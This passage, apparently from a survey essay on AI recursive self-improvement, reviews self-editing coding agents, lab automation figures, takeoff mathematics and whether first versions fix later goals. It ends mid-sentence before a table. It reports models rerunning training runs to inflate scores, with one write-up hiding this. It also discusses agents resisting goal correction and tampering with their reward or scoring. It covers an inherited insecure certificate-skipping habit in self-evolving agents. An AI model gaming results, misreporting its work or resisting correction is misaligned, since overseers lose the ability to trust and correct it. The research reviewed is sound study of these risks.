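Testing is also the most expensive part of these systems. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, asked whether a program could improve itself without it. In each round, their system, ELITE, reads the current agent's code and lists several weaknesses. It writes a separate fix for each, always starting from that same code. It then decides which fixes complement each other and which overlap or conflict, and writes a new agent that combines the compatible ones. No version attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. Until then, the only checks are mechanical, such as whether the program starts and whether its tools respond.

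On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% from the same start and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, both within two tasks of ELITE. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. When Ren and colleagues removed the mechanical checks, performance collapsed.

ELITE never gives the program its score, so the program can't game it. But nothing in the loop would catch a change that looks sensible and makes the agent worse. The method depends on how well the model can judge code by reading it, and the model stayed fixed. The near-tie also suggests a different interpretation of the earlier systems. If a model can find most of the available improvements by reading the code, much of their costly evolution may have been rediscovering what a capable engineer could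 have written at the start. The scores measure how well the final agent writes code, not whether later versions were any better at proposing changes.

### Where the gains level off

None of these programs has taken off, and most improved more slowly as their runs went on. AIDE² kept rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none of its last 14 attempts succeeded. These results show no sign of acceleration, but they don't confirm a plateau, since the program was still improving late in the run. Runs of a week or two are too short to test Yudkowsky's prediction that such programs would mostly either get stuck or take off.

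Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general explanation of why such programs slow down. In their argument, published in September, an agent that keeps revising its work will run into diminishing returns as long as the set of changes it can reach stays the same. Let *V*₀ be the quality of the first version, *B* the highest quality within reach, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains from each round. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

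$$\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \eta_3 + \cdots \le B - V_0$$

If an agent starts at 60% and can't exceed 100%, it can gain at most 40 points, however many rounds it runs. It could gain one point a round for 40 rounds, or 20 points, then 10, then 5, and so on without end. To gain one point a round forever, it would have to raise *B*, which means finding changes that it could not have made before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think that a program may be able to improve itself for a while without changing its weights. Suppose an agent writes a script that lets it run tests in isolation, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then use fixes that it previously couldn't check. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can do but don't make them more skilful. On this view, a fixed model eventually limits how far the program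 can improve, but the program may improve quickly and unpredictably before it reaches that limit. They conclude that safety checks triggered only by retraining could miss important changes.

The mathematics is elementary, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions. One is that quality has a maximum. This is true of any benchmark scored out of 100%, but it may not be true of science or engineering. A score that flattens near the top of a benchmark may reflect the benchmark's limit rather than the program's. Another is that the model's weights set the final limit. Even if they do, that limit could be far above what the model can do unaided, because a model that writes programs can build tools that do things it can't do itself.

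Their evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. They gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code that changed also fell from one saved version to the next. But they found the same decline in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be unrelated to a fixed set of changes. Nobody can yet measure that set directly. They have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and record both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts.

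More copies of the same model helped little. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents from one family of models on 55 tasks. A majority failed each of 23 tasks, including some that all 30 failed. Choosing the best answer from such a group reaches the best member's limit sooner but can't exceed it. This supports Hall's view that a community of minds needs variety more than size, although the experiment had no mixed group for comparison.

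Stronger models still benefit from scaffold improvements. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a fixed improver revise only the memory system around a model, including its store of skills and the rules for using them. On a benchmark of retail customer-service conversations, the success rate rose from 58.3% to 76.1% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 72.4% to 87.9% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gains were largest on the longest tasks, where agents tend to lose track of what they still have to do.

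How much a scaffold can add may depend on the model inside it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went. With a strong model, this worked better than processes people laid out in advance, but with a medium one it did worse.

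## How far AI laboratories have closed the loop, and how fast it could run

Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite almost everything except the model they depend on. AI laboratories replace the model, and they now use each one to help build the next. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop that runs without people, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have one.

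### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), gives the best-known figures. By its count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines weren't typed by a person either. But writing code may not have been what slowed the work.

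Favaro and Clark also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They call this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this useful work would have taken a person four years, but it did not bring Anthropic's next model forward by that much.

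The evidence on code quality is weaker. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks changed from month to month.

### Counting research

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task: make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't imply that real training runs got 52 times faster.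 Comparing the models' results is more informative, but the test covers only work with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

A second experiment left more to the agents. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

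Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only the session up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is easy to win because the researchers had chosen badly in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. Whether a researcher would gain by always following the model depends on how often researchers go wrong, which the test doesn't measure.

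Measuring the share of research that AI does requires dividing research into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and scored each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are its staff's judgements, but the list is public, so outsiders can at least see which scores change.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

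In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

According to the announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The newsletter The Rundown AI explained that OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time its agents spend running and dividing by eight hours, so an agent that makes no progress all day counts as much as one that makes a discovery. Spending also measures the amount of AI used rather than what it achieves. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August,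 and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

OpenAI's November figures are closer to a test of ability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. A 46% success rate is valuable to a researcher who can discard the failures, but much less so for an unsupervised agent. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agent would complete all five about 2% of the time.

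OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the source of those figures, lists lines of code and experiments among the outputs of research. They are outputs only in a limited sense, since a laboratory can run many more experiments and learn little. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its metrics, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

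### How much faster do researchers work?

The feedback loop depends on how much sooner the next model arrives, or how much better it is. The closest quantity anyone has measured is "uplift", the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output.

The simplest way to estimate how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that software developers can overestimate such gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed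 them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

One reason for inflated answers may be that people who can do a task three times faster take on more tasks that were barely worth doing. Respondents to METR's own survey (2026) reported a median speedup of 3 times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

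Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the uplift from coding agents using Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every economic model in Kwa (2026) implies an uplift of more than 2 times from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which is a strong one because people have less reason to keep code short when writing it takes almost no effort.

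A controlled experiment avoids both self-reports and line counts. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This estimate is the cleanest but also the narrowest, because it compares two models rather than work with and without AI, and because optimising a script is the kind of task models do best.

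### Two tests of whole projects

An AI that doubles a good researcher's output may still be unable to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access.

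Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Both acknowledged in their private reasoning that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. This makes it harder for a laboratory to delegate research, because someone then has to check every result.

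Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, since both Fable models also struggled to make a known idea work.

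The standard was hard to meet, because a published method is one that succeeded out of many attempts, and most people with the same budget might not match it either. The test also used only one paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less specific goal, which was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar inputs. The agent worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, extra money for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

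They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering with almost no help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

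The agents failed at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their boldest ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote up what remained. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

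Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike the models in Epoch AI's test. The two tests used different models, but they also created different incentives. Epoch AI's models had a score to beat and could raise it by luck if they repeated runs, whereas luck could not have made a weak paper good. As with the self-editing agents, a visible score seems to encourage cheating.

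Two rejected papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. A more important uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much AI progress needs this kind of research. Anthropic argues that it needs little, because ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that. If Anthropic is right, the agents' weak judgement will slow the loop but not stop it, as long as a few people supply the direction. But someone still has to decide which of many possible fixes is worth a large training run, and the agents handled such decisions badly.

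### Gain per generation and generation time

Suppose that AI does take over most of the work. How fast could the loop run? Economists' models resemble Bostrom's equation but treat researchers and computers separately. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers, so that an amount of computing power *C* supports *C* × *A* of them. Forethought derives this equation for how *A* grows:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

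Here δ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.74, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date even if the number of chips stays the same. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at that date.

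The equation describes an explosion only in the amount of research labour, because *A* measures how efficiently AI researchers run, not how good they are. A vast number of agents that all abandon their best ideas after five hours might not make much more progress than a few such agents.

Forethought's more basic objection is that the equation treats each improvement as available the moment someone finds it. A better training method helps only after someone has used it to train a model, which takes time. The generation time is the time from one version of a system to the working successor it helped to build. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew slowly for a similar reason, since it depended on delayed neutrons.

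Take a system whose ability doubles with every generation. If each generation takes six months, ability grows fourfold a year, a fast but ordinary exponential. Now let each generation take 0.7 times as long as the one before, so that the first takes 6 months, the second 4.2 and the third 2.94. The total time for endlessly many generations is

$$6 + 4.2 + 2.94 + \cdots = \frac{6}{1-0.7} = 20 \text{ months}$$

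Ability then doubles infinitely many times in 20 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation had the same form, with each step half as long as the last. Finally, if no generation can take less than a month, the cycle reaches that floor after six generations, about 17.6 months in. From then on ability doubles every month, which is exponential growth again, but at about 4,000-fold a year.

| Generation time | Ability after 12 months | After 20 months | After 32 months |
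|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Shrinks by 30% each time, to a minimum of one month | 4 times | 256 times | About a million times |
| Shrinks by 30% each time, with no minimum | 4 times | Infinite | No value |

The growth curve can become vertical only if generations keep getting shorter, however large the gain from each one. Suppose ability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of its current ability. Ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. If each generation takes six months, this takes two years, and ability passes 10 trillion six months later. The curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical, because only finitely many six-month generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

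Forethought turns this into a theorem with two conditions. Write *T*ₙ for the length of the *n*th generation and *A*ₙ for ability after it. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \cdots \ \text{is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_n \to \infty$$

Generations can keep getting shorter without the process ever reaching an asymptote. If the *n*th generation takes 6/*n* months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the first hundred take about 31 months and the first thousand about 45, but the total grows without limit as generations are added.

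An asymptote is also a poor guide to danger. If the *n*th generation instead takes 6/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* as much ability as the first, all the generations together take about 50 years, and ability becomes infinite at the end of that time. But after 45 years it has risen by only about 225 times what the first generation added, while the system with a one-month floor improved a millionfold in under three years. Forethought adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times faster than the present trend, because society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of progress.

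### What keeps a generation from getting shorter

Forethought considers it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but developing a better way to train a large model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The shortest loops, such as scaffold rewriting, cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they will probably run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. The scaffold experiments so far are consistent with this.

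Training time is the most obvious limit on how short a generation can be. Suppose each generation takes four months of research and two of training, and doubles the system's ability. The system then improves fourfold a year. If AI doubles the speed of the research, a generation takes four months and the yearly improvement is eightfold. If AI quadruples the speed, the improvement is sixteenfold. Even if research were instant, the two months of training would limit improvement to 64-fold a year. Disagreement over whether AI speeds up research by a factor nearer 2 or 4 therefore matters a good deal now, but would matter less as research became a smaller part of the cycle. Better methods could also shorten the training, though a laboratory may prefer to keep the run as long as before and train a more capable model.

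A laboratory's experiments share a limited supply of chips. An agent can write a test in minutes, but if agents propose ten times as many experiments and the laboratory has no more computing power, most of those experiments have to wait. Anthropic already has far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, and expects computing power to limit the speed of progress if people ever leave the loop. The scarcity makes it more valuable to judge well which experiments to run. More efficient software lets a laboratory do more with its existing chips, but new chips depend on factories, power supplies and a supply chain that no laboratory controls.

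People also limit how fast the loop can run, for now. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and has added an automated reviewer. A company can remove this limit whenever it likes, unlike the limits on chips, but it would then know less about what it is building. Anthropic has also called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development down.

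With a floor on cycle time, Forethought expects an explosion to start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle can't get shorter, and flatten as improvements run out. During the acceleration, nobody could tell from the growth rate whether an asymptote lay ahead, since that depends on how the cycle behaves later. In the worked example, all three systems are four times as capable after a year. The only early sign of a difference is that the second generation took 4.2 months in two cases and 6 months in the other. Forethought suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, which can't be inferred from any of the figures on code or agent-workdays.

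The choice of measure is another problem. Anthropic cites METR's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later, and recently doubled about every four months. But a time horizon behaves rather like the average time between mistakes, so it could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model remained poor at everything else.

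### Forecasts

The best-known account of how the loop might close is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI speeds up research at one leading company, and AI systems overtake the best human researchers in 2027.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed one of the company's warning levels for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon has not reached those levels. FutureSearch's lower number doesn't necessarily mean that it expects slower progress than Clark does, because it is predicting what a company will announce, while he is predicting what AI will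 be able to do.

The research speed-up central to *AI 2027* is the right quantity to look at, but surveys, line counts and experiments have not yet established how large it is. The scenario also requires AI to progress from making researchers faster to being able to replace the best of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% and the two rejected papers suggest that this step was still large in mid-2026. But Owen and Bye warn that progress has been exceptionally fast, and the models in both tests are no longer the newest.

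Even if AI overtakes the best researchers in 2027, we still won't know how long each generation of models will take. A laboratory with a thousand tireless AI agents, each as good as its best researcher, would still have to train each new model and share out its chips. It is easier to check whether AI can replace researchers. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers with newer models. If AI is about to replace the best researchers, agents in such tests should begin to match unpublished human work by the end of 2027, without anyone telling them which ideas to keep.

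## Does the first version decide what later versions want?

If AI systems replace the best human researchers, they will also take over many decisions about what their successors are like. A seed AI would make such decisions from the start, guided by its goal system. ("Want" here means to work towards something and doesn't imply feelings.) People write or train the first goal system. There are three arguments that doing so settles the goals of every later version, and each relies on different assumptions.

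### Goal-keeping, power and copying

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published the best-known argument that later versions will keep the first version's goals. A program can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already has. A program working to cure malaria would reject a rewrite that made it work on chess instead, because that would mean less progress on malaria. It would accept a rewrite that made it faster, because a faster version would make more progress.

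The argument from power is that nobody else could change those goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that the first self-modifying AI to surpass people would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He did not expect it to behave like a human dictator, since people evolved a tendency to abuse power and an AI need not have one. But if its goals were wrong, nobody could overrule it. This argument depends on a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky thought most likely. If several systems improve at a similar pace, the first one's goals are only one influence among many.

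Copying can preserve a flaw without foresight or power on the program's part. A successor is often its predecessor with a few changes, so a flaw stays until someone or something removes it. The program need not value the flaw or even detect it. A mistake in the first goal system would persist through copying because nobody looks for it, rather than because the program defends it, as in goal-keeping.

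### Which programs keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only some kinds of program. Their agent has a utility function that gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize the total score, giving each step slightly less weight than the one before. It can replace its utility function at any step.

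Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores points for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it install a new utility function, one that returns the top score whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It installs the new function, since every future step will then get full marks.
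- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts its own moves as if the change would not affect them. It has no reason to prefer either option, so it may change its goals by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but predicts that the changed agent would stop trying to win. It leaves its goals alone.

To illustrate the difference, suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a perfect score of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Suppose also that the agent now averages 0.6 a step. After the change, it would play carelessly and average 0.1 by the old scoring.

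| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts by choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, such as making itself faster, even if it can rewrite anything at any time. They also warned that agents built to maximise reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to behave like the hedonistic agent. So designers have to build agents to keep their goals, because intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

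The theorem covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess agent would not redefine winning, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

Goal-keeping also makes designers' mistakes harder to fix. If they give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to replace it, the agent will resist, because it judges the replacement worse by its current function. Designers might try to avoid this by having the agent learn its goals gradually, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it may then rewrite itself to stop learning, to keep the goals it already has.

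### Programs that choose imperfectly

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action, which a seed AI, starting below human ability, would certainly not do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what happens when the agent's choices can fall slightly short of the best. Let ε be the largest shortfall in any choice and γ the weight of each step relative to the one before. The value that the agent may be losing by step *t*, in the worst case, is

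$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that can be lost, which is 100 if γ is 0.99. With ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500, and it reaches the full 100 by about step 920.

The loss grows because the agent gives distant harm so little weight. A rewrite might work perfectly for 919 steps and then ruin everything. Measured from the first step, that ruin is a loss of 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁹, or just under 0.01, so an agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 might accept the rewrite. If the agent cared less about the future, it could go wrong much sooner. With γ at 0.9, the possible loss reaches the maximum in fewer than 70 steps.

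Tětek and colleagues found that if the agent instead chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, the ability to rewrite itself makes matters no worse. With the same numbers as before, the loss from an error of 0.01 in its goals is at most 2 out of 100, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. Wrong beliefs about the world don't lead to growing losses either, but the losses can be enormous from the start. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, the formula gives a limit of about 99.5.

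These are worst cases, in which the agent's small errors all push it towards disaster. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can rewrite anything and that no person ever corrects it, and they do not expect every such agent to do so badly. Still, their result undermines the simplest version of the goal-keeping argument. A seed AI's earliest versions would be the worst at predicting the effects of their own rewrites, so the goals its makers gave it would be most at risk at the beginning. Yudkowsky made a related concession in 2001, when he wrote that if the system that takes off is crude enough, perhaps no amount of programming or training could give it structures that last.

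### An AI that wants correction

Yudkowsky borrowed his approach from engineering. An engineer should design a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, even though a forecast of the bridge's revenue should assume only half the expected traffic. He therefore planned for the hardest case, in which takeoff happens within weeks or hours and the first version has to get through it without one unrecoverable error. He thought a careful designer should not rely on retraining the system later, because a capable enough AI could resist.

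He also thought it "nearly certain" that the programmers would make errors. The two positions are compatible only if the AI can recover from its makers' mistakes, so he divided the work into three problems:

- *Content* is what the AI needs to decide a particular question correctly.
- *Acquisition* is the ability to learn such content.
- *Structure* is whatever makes the AI want to learn it.

He illustrates the division with an imaginary planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose the programmers of a traffic-control AI wrongly favour the right. An AI that has only the content they gave it will send cars down the right for ever. If it can also acquire new content, it could find out that driving on the left is safer. But it will look for that evidence and change its behaviour only if its structure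 makes it treat the programmers' rule as their attempt to prevent accidents.

Yudkowsky guessed that acquisition, or learning what people value, was harder than structure in absolute terms. But it resembles other kinds of learning, so anyone who builds an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous will already have solved most of that problem. Ordinary AI research would not supply the structure. He thought mistakes in content would be only small risks if the structure was good, but an AI without a good structure would have no reason to use its intelligence to find them.

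But programmers have to write the structure too. A sound structure can correct their mistakes about lying, but if they make a mistake about whose corrections count, nothing else in the AI will correct it. Yudkowsky took some comfort in the fact that a structure has limited complexity, whereas moral content is endless. Similarly, human genes specify how to wire the brain's memory system but not a lifetime of memories. On this plan, the first version still shapes all the later ones, but through a much smaller part that people have a better chance of getting right.

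### The initial dynamic

In 2001 this was still mostly a list of requirements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a specific proposal for what the first version should do, based on people's "volition". In the essay's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request without helping him. His volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

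The proposal extends this to everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky intended this only as an "initial dynamic", a process that runs first and works out what should replace it. If people's considered wishes favoured a different procedure, or no AI at all, the system would rewrite itself accordingly or shut down. The programmers would not have to get everything right the first time. But since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", they would have to start with a process good enough to work out what should replace it.

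The first process must also avoid closing off options. Yudkowsky objected to an AI that grants each person's wishes separately because it could never revise its rules about who counts as a person or how people's wishes interact. No one person's wishes could settle those rules. A process based on everyone's wishes together could later turn itself into one that grants each person's wishes separately, but not the reverse.

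He also considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge might reject even a good outcome. Most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

Nobody knows whether different reasonable starting points would all lead to much the same final system. If they would, the programmers could choose any of them. Otherwise, each might settle into a different system that endorses itself, and Yudkowsky accepted that the builders' choices could then make a huge difference. This partly concedes his critic Bill Hibbard's complaint that the builders would choose the values. Yudkowsky had no program that could carry out the proposal, and he declared parts of the essay obsolete before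 he had finished it.

### Correction by retraining

All of this assumes that the program chooses its own successor, but at present people do. A laboratory trains a new model, tests it, and changes the training data or the grading if the model behaves badly. The old model cannot block the new one, so any attachment it has to its goals makes little difference. On this view, values come from training, and people have a chance to correct them with each new version.

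*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) provides good evidence that training data shapes this kind of behaviour. The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only what the training text contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of AI-generated documents about AIs behaving either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model multiple-choice questions about what an AI assistant would do. In one question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

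| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The effect lasted through further training, which was the same for all four models and included safety examples. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But early training did not simply determine the result, because the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one.

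Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, so developers could correct a model's tendencies without starting again. The evidence is limited because the models are small and choosing an answer about an imaginary AI is different from acting when something is at stake. It also supports the idea that later models can inherit tendencies from earlier ones, since AI systems wrote the documents that changed the next model's behavior, although people decided what the documents should show.

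### An inherited flaw

People can correct a flaw only if they find it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests how easily a flaw can survive in programs that rewrite themselves. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn readable code into code a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to other programs and the same trick to any new compiler it builds. Reading the new compiler's source code would not reveal the trick.

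Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents practice tasks in which every test server had a certificate that could not pass the check that a website is genuine, so only code that skipped the check could succeed. Within three generations, the system, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, added a standing instruction to skip the check.

They then set it ten ordinary tasks, three times each, on websites with valid certificates. All 30 solutions skipped the certificate check, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. Versions that had practised on the same tasks with valid certificates produced no insecure solutions. The flaw also appeared where web access was incidental, such as in code to fetch a user's picture, and even in a task named "secure_fetch".

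The most important test of inheritance was changing the practice tasks. Roesner and Kohno took a contaminated version of each of three systems and let it keep evolving under different conditions. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

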